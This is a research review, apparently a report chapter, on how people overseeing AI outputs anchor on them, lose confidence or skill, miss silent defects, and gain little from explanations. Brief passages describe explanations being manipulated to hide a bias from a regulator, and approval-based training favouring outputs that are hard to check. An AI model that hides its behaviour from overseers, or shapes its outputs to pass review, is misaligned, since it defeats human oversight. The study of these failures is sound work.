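The stronger evidence for anchoring comes from a statistical model of the final estimates, which gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. If an expert's own estimate was 20% and the AI's was 40%, the expert would move nearly halfway and cross the 25% threshold without accepting the AI's figure. Giving advice nearly half the weight is reasonable if the adviser is about as accurate as you are and its errors are independent of yours. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimates when these were poor, although by less.

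Half of the assessments had a 10-second countdown. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. But under time pressure, the average error in those cases rose from 19 percentage points to 28, and the weight pathologists gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. The change in error is weaker evidence than the change in weight because it is based on only 19 cases in each condition. Pathologists relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone.

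### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Interfaces often make disagreeing with an AI more work than accepting its recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the original study, reports more mixed results than that summary suggests.

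Participants recruited online checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each table came with a value "according to the AI", which the researchers had written. Some participants only had to mark a wrong value as incorrect, while the others also had to type in the correct one.

Participants who had to type their corrections made fewer of them and accepted more wrong values, but they also rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised their criterion for rejecting a value without lowering their sensitivity to errors. That can still be dangerous in a hospital, if the interface makes radiologists less willing to mark a bleed the tool missed.

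Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those where the AI had taken a number from the wrong cell. When finding the error required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission, they caught only 31%. They spent about as long on wrong values as on right ones.

Participants who were sceptical of AI let fewer errors through and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct values. A 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect, perhaps because the task was hard or the bonus was small.

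### After a run of correct outputs

People naturally check less carefully when a system keeps being right. In interviews reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one regular user of AI said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said they had started verifying things again because an AI had cited an article that did not exist.

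The same researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Its code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining confident. Visible failures therefore seem to prompt closer checking, though it was unclear from the interviews whether this lasts after the failure has passed.

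Older research on automation gives more direct evidence about the effect of a good track record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Beck and colleagues found no such effect. They showed half of the participants three correct AI values first and the other half three wrong ones, but this made no difference to how well people checked the next seven. Three values may be too few to build trust, and four of the next seven were wrong, so any trust that did form had little time to strengthen. The result counts against the idea that first impressions of an AI are decisive, but it is weaker evidence about a reviewer who has watched a tool succeed for months.

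Reviewers are partly rational to check less after a run of successes, since a good track record is a reason to defer to the system. But success on ordinary cases reveals little about how the system handles unusual ones.

### The same grade from a colleague or an AI

Most of these experiments don't compare an AI adviser with a human one, so they can't show whether people defer to machines in particular or to advice in general. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) made that comparison with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a student's work with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were correct. The researchers told some teachers that the grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the proposed grade was too harsh, and the rest saw work that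 deserved 2, so it was too generous.

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought the grade came from an AI. Their own grades were off by an average of 1.39 points with the colleague's label and 1.59 with the AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.30 points, or 22% of the error under the colleague's label. When the grade was too generous, teachers were off by about 1.9 points with the colleague's label and 1.8 with the AI's, but this difference was not significant.

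The list of correct answers made the right grade easy to work out, so teachers probably failed more because they were unwilling to override the grader than because they couldn't spot the error. Teachers who rated the grader as more competent tended to change the harsh grade less. But they gave those ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying a choice they had already made. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, held postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between some of these groups are uncertain.

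The AI label made a modest difference. Teachers left much of a three-point error uncorrected even when they believed a colleague had made it. In the experiment described below, Kahn and colleagues also found that people changed their answers only slightly more often in response to an AI than to a human analyst. Much of what looks like automation bias may be the effect of seeing someone else's answer first.

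### Rejecting correct advice

Under-reliance can be a bigger problem than over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shapes of their wings and tails. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to answer, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, the public followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

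The cadets' training may explain their lower figure, but they also needed advice less. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public.

Rejecting a system's correct output can be as deadly as accepting wrong output. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

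Medical experts also tend to hold on to their own view. The pathologists seemed reluctant to accept advice that contradicted them, whether or not it was right. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight.

One possible explanation is that people defend a view once they have one. Participants in the aircraft experiment committed to a view before seeing any advice, and the radiologists had years of training to draw on. The people answering film questions often had no view to defend. But this is a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways and none of them tested it.

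### Experts and laypeople

In the puzzle experiment, people followed the AI in 80% of the cases where it was wrong and they had chosen to consult it. The figure in the pathology experiment was 7%, but that is a share of all assessments made with the AI, including those where it was right. Much of the gap comes from this difference in what the researchers counted, so the gap alone doesn't show that experts are far more resistant to wrong recommendations.

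The figures are much closer if we count the puzzles more like the pathology cases. Wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points in the first puzzle experiment, and the AI was wrong about half the time, so its errors led to roughly 7 fewer correct answers per 100 puzzles. The match is partly luck, because one figure is a net difference between groups and the other is a count of individual reversals. Still, after this adjustment there is little reason to think laypeople are ten times as gullible as pathologists.

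Expertise and realistic work probably help somewhat. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that several studies that found automation bias used online workers on tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks similar to their own jobs found much weaker bias or none. The survey suggests that the online workers had no incentive to review the advice properly. This can only be part of the explanation, because money had limited effects in the film experiments and none in the emissions experiment, and the Greek teachers were experts on a familiar task.

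All of these experiments also exposed people to far more errors than a useful tool would make. The AI was wrong on about half of the puzzles, on four of the seven emissions values that counted, and on nearly all of the film questions. A radiologist whose tool errs on one scan in ten, or one in a hundred, gets much less practice at disagreeing with it. Their mistakes can also harm a patient, which may make them check more carefully. None of the experiments followed reviewers for long enough to find out whether the lack of practice or the higher stakes matters more.

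## What reliance does to a reviewer's confidence and skill

A reviewer who works with an AI for months may become more or less sure of their own judgement, and that judgement may get worse. A short experiment would miss these changes, but either one affects how well they review later recommendations.

### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

In *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation*, Lee and Moray (1994) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant and choose between manual and automatic control. People generally relied on whichever they trusted more, the automation or themselves.

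This rule is sensible if both beliefs are accurate. A reviewer's self-confidence is how likely they think their own judgement is to be right, and it is calibrated if it matches how often they are right. In the earlier example of 1,000 head scans, a radiologist who knows they read blurred scans better than the AI reads those and leaves the clear ones to the AI, which gives 945 correct readings.

Now suppose the radiologist loses confidence and expects to do worse than the AI even on the blurred scans. They hand those over to the AI too, and the total falls to 900.

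The damage from overconfidence is harder to see. If the radiologist adopts both the AI's wrong reading and its confidence, they have no reason to look again or ask a colleague. If that confidence spreads to their own readings, they may also start overruling the AI on clear scans, where it is right 97% of the time.

### Taking on the AI's confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether people's confidence moves toward the stated confidence of an AI they work with. They recruited 270 Americans online to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and years of education. Participants made 40 guesses alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and rated their confidence in each guess from 51% to 100%. The AI was right on 80% of its cases, and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%. People were right about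 64% of the time without help.

Even in the middle stage, participants answered each question and rated their confidence before they saw the AI's answer to it, so the study measured how sure they felt of their own judgement separately from how much they believed the AI.

Participants' confidence moved closer to the AI's, with the average gap shrinking by 0.42 standard deviations in the middle stage. In the last stage, without the AI, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. The shift was about the same size whether the AI gave advice, shared the decision or made it alone while the participant watched. Participants' own accuracy did not change.

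Half of the participants were told after each guess whether they had been right. In the middle stage, their confidence moved 0.32 standard deviations towards the AI's, compared with 0.53 for participants who got no feedback. In the last stage, the shift was no longer statistically significant with feedback, but was still 0.41 standard deviations without it. The experiment shows that the shift can persist for another 40 guesses, but not whether it lasts for days or weeks.

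The main weakness is that every participant saw the AI, so we can't tell how making 80 more guesses without it would have changed their confidence. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which a general rise in confidence can't explain. But people with unusually high scores tend to score closer to the average when measured again. Giving another group an equally accurate AI that claimed only 65% confidence would have been a better test.

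To measure calibration, Li and colleagues sorted each person's answers into four bands by stated confidence, and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

Calibration error = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub>/*N*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in band *b* and *N* is the total number of answers. Someone who gets 26 of 40 guesses right, or 65%, and always says they are 70% confident has an error of 5 percentage points. If working with the AI leads them to say 78%, the error rises to 13 points, even though they guess as well as before.

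In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence level took them further from their own accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so the same shift helped them. An AI that expressed less confidence might therefore have improved most participants' calibration.

At the start of the experiment, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but in the two later stages the correlation was close to zero. This is a problem for any arrangement that uses confidence to decide whose answer to follow. In one version of the experiment, the computer chose whichever answer had the higher confidence, and pairs with a badly calibrated human got fewer answers right (a correlation of −0.43 between calibration error and accuracy).

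When participants made the final decision themselves, the badly calibrated ones were more likely to keep a wrong answer that the AI had correctly contradicted, and less likely to abandon a right one. Borrowed confidence can therefore lead to under-reliance as well as over-reliance. But these are correlations across participants, some of whom may have been badly calibrated before they used the AI, so they don't show how much the shift in confidence reduced accuracy.

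### Confident about broken code

The 36 programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues often missed silent defects in a coding agent's work and were poor judges of whether they had caught them. Each programmer had six short tasks: two with correct code, two with visible failures and two with silent defects. The instructions warned that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result. They missed or failed to fix the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Seeing their results after three tasks barely lowered their confidence in the next three.

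Few of the failures came from not checking at all. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but they often chose checks that did not expose the defect. In one task, the agent's code for a customer's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Only 35 cases included a check that exposed the defect, and in five of those the participant saw the evidence but did not recognise what it meant.

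The experiment shows that a reviewer's confidence is a poor indicator of whether they have caught an error. Their rating of how thoroughly they checked was more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking almost a full point higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they fixed. The experiment doesn't show that the agent inflated anyone's confidence, because it had no group that wrote the code without an agent.

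A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and some defects were far harder to find than others. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive, which seems right.

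### The weaker evidence for self-doubt

The evidence that AI makes people doubt good judgements is much weaker than the evidence that it makes them too confident. The evidence of overconfidence comes from the income experiment, from Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers, who were more confident when they had access to an AI, and from the film-trivia participants, who became more confident while getting more answers wrong.

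People sometimes give up correct answers when an AI disagrees, as the datasets collected by Berger and colleagues showed. But we can't tell from a switch alone whether a person lost confidence in themselves, because under Lee and Moray's rule, they can also switch when their trust in the AI rises while their self-confidence stays the same.

The income experiment can't settle this either. Participants who received advice and first disagreed with the AI ended up agreeing with it at least 61% of the time, but the researchers could not track how confidence changed after particular kinds of disagreement. Measuring self-doubt directly would have required recording someone's confidence in a correct answer, showing them a wrong answer from the AI, and then asking how confident they still were.

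The closest evidence comes from an earlier experiment by Chong and colleagues, which Li and colleagues summarise. People became less confident in themselves after learning that they had made a mistake. Their self-confidence also fell when the AI became less accurate, because the joint decisions went wrong more often. They seem to have taken some of the blame for errors that the AI had helped to cause. A reviewer who reacted this way would start to doubt their own judgement when it was most needed.

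### Colonoscopies without the AI

A drop in self-confidence would be justified if the reviewer's skill had also declined. The best-known evidence for such a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. One measure of the doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Hospitals increasingly use AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

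Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

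But the study was observational, and more than the AI changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which would have helped to test whether they were rushed. They also had no comparison group of centres that never introduced the AI.

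The drop is harder to interpret because doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but a meta-analysis of randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. The doctors' own performance may have fallen so far that AI only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because exposure to it had made the participating doctors worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison. Alternatively, something else about the second period may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

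Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. Doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget in three months how to recognise an adenoma. They could more easily have got used to the AI looking for adenomas and paid less attention when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less when they used AI during colonoscopy. A lapse in attention harms the patient as much as a loss of skill, but it may be quicker to reverse.

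### Studies that found no lasting loss

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only this one study. A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), later found none. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

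| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues note that during the period when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided performance, the doctors were still using AI on other days. They suggest that the doctors' decline may be temporary and fade once the AI is gone, which would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of skill.

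The Norwegian result is only modestly reassuring. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The confidence interval for this group also includes a drop from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the roughly two-year study, which could have hidden a loss. Some of them performed very few examinations in the last phase.

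Other studies suggest the same thing but have similar problems. Okumura and colleagues tracked unaided colonoscopies for three years after their hospital introduced AI and found no decline in performance, which an editorial in *Endoscopy* called *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later did better, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

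Together, these studies make it plausible that using AI weakens people's unaided performance in some conditions, but they don't establish that it usually does or that the effect lasts. A randomised trial in which some doctors start using AI later than others would be much more informative.

### How lost practice hides itself

If reliance does weaken skill, the reviewer may be slow to notice. People learn how good their judgement is by deciding cases alone and finding out whether they were right. When an AI supplies the answer first, the reviewer learns only how well they do with its help. Their self-confidence then rests on their record from before they had the AI, or on the AI's successes.

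The AI can also appear to improve as the reviewer gets worse. Suppose it misreads 100 of 1,000 scans, and the radiologist notices 60 of those errors. If nobody finds the other 40, the AI seems to be right 94% of the time. If the radiologist loses practice and notices only 30, it seems to be right 97% of the time, although the AI hasn't changed. The radiologist now trusts the AI more and, if they realise that they are out of practice, has less confidence in themselves. By Lee and Moray's rule, they hand over more cases, get even less practice and notice even fewer errors.

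The evidence covers only parts of this proposed loop. Studies of airline pilots support the link between practice and skill. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of 126 pilots in which recent flying practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a difficult approach by hand. They also cite simulator evidence that pilots who rely on automation retain their hand-control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. But they acknowledge that none of their evidence isolates the effect of a change in practice on later unaided detection.

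Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the AI's training can make the problem worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an AI did well. If tired or unskilled reviewers approve anything that reads smoothly, training on their approvals could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next version would then be harder to review properly. The concern is reasonable for any system trained on approval, but Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop only as a possibility and do not test it.

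Mitchell and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer." Much of the research they cite is about people who use AI to write, code or learn, and some of it relies on users' self-reports. They argue that the user of an AI agent is now also its overseer, which is often true. But someone who has an AI write an essay is not practising the same task as someone who checks scans for errors, and may lose different skills.

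### What a better checker does to the incentive to practise

An organisation can let its staff's skills decline without being careless. Gan and Gan model an organisation that checks its work with both people and an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. The organisation chooses how much practice and training to pay for, and bears the full cost of any errors that get through. The better the checker, the fewer extra errors more skilled staff would catch while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice.

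Their simulation compares three organisations that differ only in the quality of the checker. The figures are results of the model, not measurements of real organisations:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
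| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors over the long run than the one with the weakest (8.8% compared with 15.0%). It could spend more money on maintaining its reviewers' skill to be safer when the checker is unavailable. That may be worthwhile in a hospital but wasteful in an office that can wait until the checker works again.

The model simulates a failure that everybody notices, such as a head-scan tool returning an error message. It leaves out automation bias and wrong answers that look normal. A reviewer with little skill left would probably be worse off with such an answer than with an obvious failure, because they would have no sign that they should stop relying on the tool.

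Organisations also can't wait for a failure before they start training. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to have any effect. If staff have exactly the skill they need when the checker fails, they will have only 73% of it by the fourth month. To still have enough by then, they would have to start with 1.37 times the minimum (1/0.9³). These rates are invented, but an organisation could estimate its own by testing staff repeatedly.

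### Proposals for preserving skill

Some professions already require practice. Gan and Gan describe American rules under which a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return, and every operator takes an annual test. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. Gan and Gan propose similar rules for people who check an AI's work. These reviewers would do a minimum amount of checking without the AI, take regular tests without it, and work under supervision if they fell below the standard.

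They would base the standard on how many errors the reviewer has to catch, rather than on hours worked. In signal detection theory, a reviewer who must catch 90% of errors while wrongly rejecting only 5% of correct outputs needs a sensitivity (*d′*) of 1.64 + 1.28, or about 2.9. The radiologist in the earlier example who overrode the AI at every disagreement had a *d′* of only 1.68. A test with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones would estimate *d′* with a standard error of about 0.25, which is precise enough to tell these two reviewers apart but not to detect a small decline between tests.

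Recommending that people practice a skill may achieve little if no one records whether they do. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

Mitchell and colleagues add measures for day-to-day work with AI agents. People would regularly do the underlying task alone, and rotate between versions of it with and without AI. Organisations would plant known errors in the AI's output and give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff. Reviewers who expect to be judged may learn to spot the planted errors rather than real ones.

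They also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, just as people adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The first reply explains why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, which suggests that reviewers can get better with experience and feedback, at least when they know someone is testing them.

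In *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum understanding a person must keep to oversee an AI in a given job. Someone who meets it can check more than whether an output sounds plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and ask for help. Institutions would test this with drills without AI, such as having a doctor review a patient record that contains planted errors. If staff can't meet the standard, the institution should redesign the work, narrow the reviewer's role or give responsibility to someone else.

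Lin and colleagues say that overseeing an AI takes less skill than doing the whole job by hand. A programmer can forget the details of a language's syntax and still understand what the code must never do. The distinction is less useful for a head scan, because checking whether a bright patch is blood takes much the same skill as reading the scan. A radiologist who can no longer read scans can therefore do little to check the AI.

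Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold. Their argument is that an AI compensates for its users' gaps in routine cases, so the gaps appear only when something unusual happens. That would explain why people discover the loss suddenly, but the loss could be gradual. They don't report an experiment that locates a threshold, and the Polish study, even taken at face value, found a moderate decline.

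Drills can also become a formality. Lin and colleagues expect that if an employer mainly rewards speed, people will give stock answers to prompts meant to make them think. They propose using such prompts selectively and counting time spent checking as good work.

None of the three papers tests whether its proposals preserve skill. Gan and Gan suggest doing so by introducing an AI checker to teams in random order, regularly testing everyone without it, and giving extra training to randomly chosen teams. Until someone does this, the best evidence for regular unaided practice is the indirect finding that pilots' recent experience predicts how well they fly by hand.

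In the head-scan example, a radiologist who read real patients' scans without the AI for practice would make 14 or 15 more errors per 100 scans than if they used it and overrode it only on blurred scans. Hospitals could keep these errors from affecting patients by using old scans with known answers. The radiologist would then learn straight away how often they are right alone, and in the income experiment that kind of feedback made people less likely to take on the AI's confidence.

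## Why explaining the model often fails to help reviewers catch errors

Practice can keep a radiologist good at reading scans, but it doesn't help them understand why the AI flagged one. The obvious remedy is an explanation, meaning an account of why the model gave its output. A local explanation covers a single case, such as why the tool flagged this scan, and a global one covers the model's behaviour in general.

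Since the late 2010s, researchers have tested whether explanations help people notice when an AI is wrong. Explanations often don't help. The exceptions are mostly cases where the explanation makes the answer itself easier to check.

### What a local explanation shows

The usual way to explain a flag on a scan is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it raised or lowered the model's output. LIME and SHAP, two well-known methods, do this by changing the input and recording how the output changes, without looking inside the model.

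LIME divides the slice into patches, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the tool on every copy. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. In this formula, each visible patch adds a fixed amount to the tool's estimate. The radiologist sees the patches with the largest amounts highlighted.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it is used to divide a payout among players who earned it together. Suppose the tool estimates a 10% probability of a bleed when a bright fleck and the swelling around it are both hidden. The estimate is 60% if only the fleck is visible, 20% if only the swelling is, and 90% if both are. Revealing the fleck adds 50 points if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 60. Revealing the swelling adds 10 or 30, so its score is 20. The two scores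 add up to 80, the full rise from 10% to 90%.

With *n* patches, the score of patch *i* is:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(S)]

Here S ranges over every set of the other patches, |S| is the number of patches in the set, and *f*(S) is the tool's output when only those patches are visible. With 50 patches there are more than a quadrillion combinations, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample of them.

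An explanation is unfaithful if it misdescribes how the model behaves. In the example, 20 of the 80 points arise only when the fleck and the swelling appear together, and the two scores don't show that. Greying out patches also produces images unlike any real scan, so the tool may be reacting to the grey. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) showed that further training can drastically change a model's explanations with little loss of accuracy. A developer could use this to hide a bias from a regulator instead of fixing it.

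Explanations can also be unstable. Suppose a tool outputs the score of whichever patch looks most like blood, and two patches on a scan score 0.81 and 0.80. A little noise from the scanner could reverse their order. The output would barely change, but a method that measures the effect of tiny changes would now attribute it entirely to the other patch. LIME can give different explanations even when run twice on the same scan, because it chooses at random which patches to hide.

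### A wrong answer comes with a reason too

Better methods might solve those problems, but even a perfectly faithful explanation would only give the reason for the tool's answer, right or wrong. The tool highlights a fleck because it is bright, so the radiologist sees the same picture whether the fleck is calcium or blood.

An explanation can help reviewers catch errors only if it looks different, on average, when the tool is wrong. In the earlier example, the tool reads 900 of 1,000 scans correctly. A radiologist might find the explanation unconvincing for 10% of the correct readings and 20% of the wrong ones. Rejecting all of those readings would catch 20 errors but create 90 new ones, leaving 830 correct readings. This approach would break even only if explanations were unconvincing nine times as often for wrong readings as for correct ones.

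Some explanations would meet that standard. If the highlight falls on a metal clip, the radiologist knows the tool has reacted to something irrelevant and can discount the flag. But this works only when the highlighted area is clearly irrelevant, which it isn't when the tool mistakes calcium for blood.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes testing whether a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have more often measured whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do, which is a different skill. The paper also cites several studies in which explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI, whether or not it was right.

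### An apartment with three bathrooms

Early experiments had already shown that people can understand a model without catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people across four experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, which starts from a base price and adds or subtracts an amount for each feature.

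The researchers randomly assigned people to see a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with the amounts either visible or hidden. The two-feature and eight-feature versions made the same predictions for all but one apartment. People who saw the amounts had a complete and faithful account of the model, so unfaithfulness can't explain the results.

In the first experiment, people who saw how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed that model's. Everyone would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model.

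The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it predicted far too high a price. People who could see these amounts could have traced the error to the $700,000 added for two bathrooms that a one-bedroom apartment hardly needs. Yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, found the same.

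Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were so busy reading the model that they overlooked the odd apartment. Their later experiments support this. When people estimated every price before seeing the model, those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. And when an on-screen note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings essentially disappeared. The note gave no further information about the model.

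These participants were laypeople, and only a couple of the apartments tested whether they could catch a large error. But clinicians have shown a similar weakness. *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), an article from the French data protection authority's research lab, describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. Some decided alone, while others received an AI recommendation with a brief justification. The two groups did about equally well overall, and both did worse than the AI. When the AI was wrong, the clinicians with its advice did worse than those without. The justification evidently didn't protect them, but the experiment doesn't show that it did any harm, because the comparison was with no advice at all.

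The kind of explanation matters as well. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises two experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which non-experts classified people's incomes or occupations. Highlighting the features that influenced the AI's output didn't improve overall performance in either experiment, and on incomes the highlighting group scored below the control group. Showing people similar examples improved performance in both. This may be because an example with a known answer is evidence about the case as well as about the algorithm.

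### When checking is easier than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) explain these failures differently in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to use it. For instance, reading an AI's argument about a passage takes about as long as reading the passage.

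In one experiment, participants had to say which of four exits a maze's path led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot studies, people were right 83.5% of the time without the AI. The AI's explanation was its route drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In the first study, with 340 people, the drawn route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance, and an exploratory analysis found that it raised accuracy too. The researchers then varied how easy the explanation was to check on the largest mazes:

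| What participants saw | Sign that the AI was wrong | Over-reliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | None | High |
| Written directions ("left, up, right...") | A step into a wall, if traced on the maze | About the same as answer only |
| Route drawn on the maze | The line crosses a wall | Lower |
| Route that stops at an illegal crossing | The line ends early | Lower |
| Route that turns blue after an illegal crossing | A change of colour | 0% |

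The last two rows come from only 16 and 15 people, so the zero is weaker evidence than it looks. But the order matches the theory's prediction, and it counts against the idea that people accept anything that comes with an explanation.

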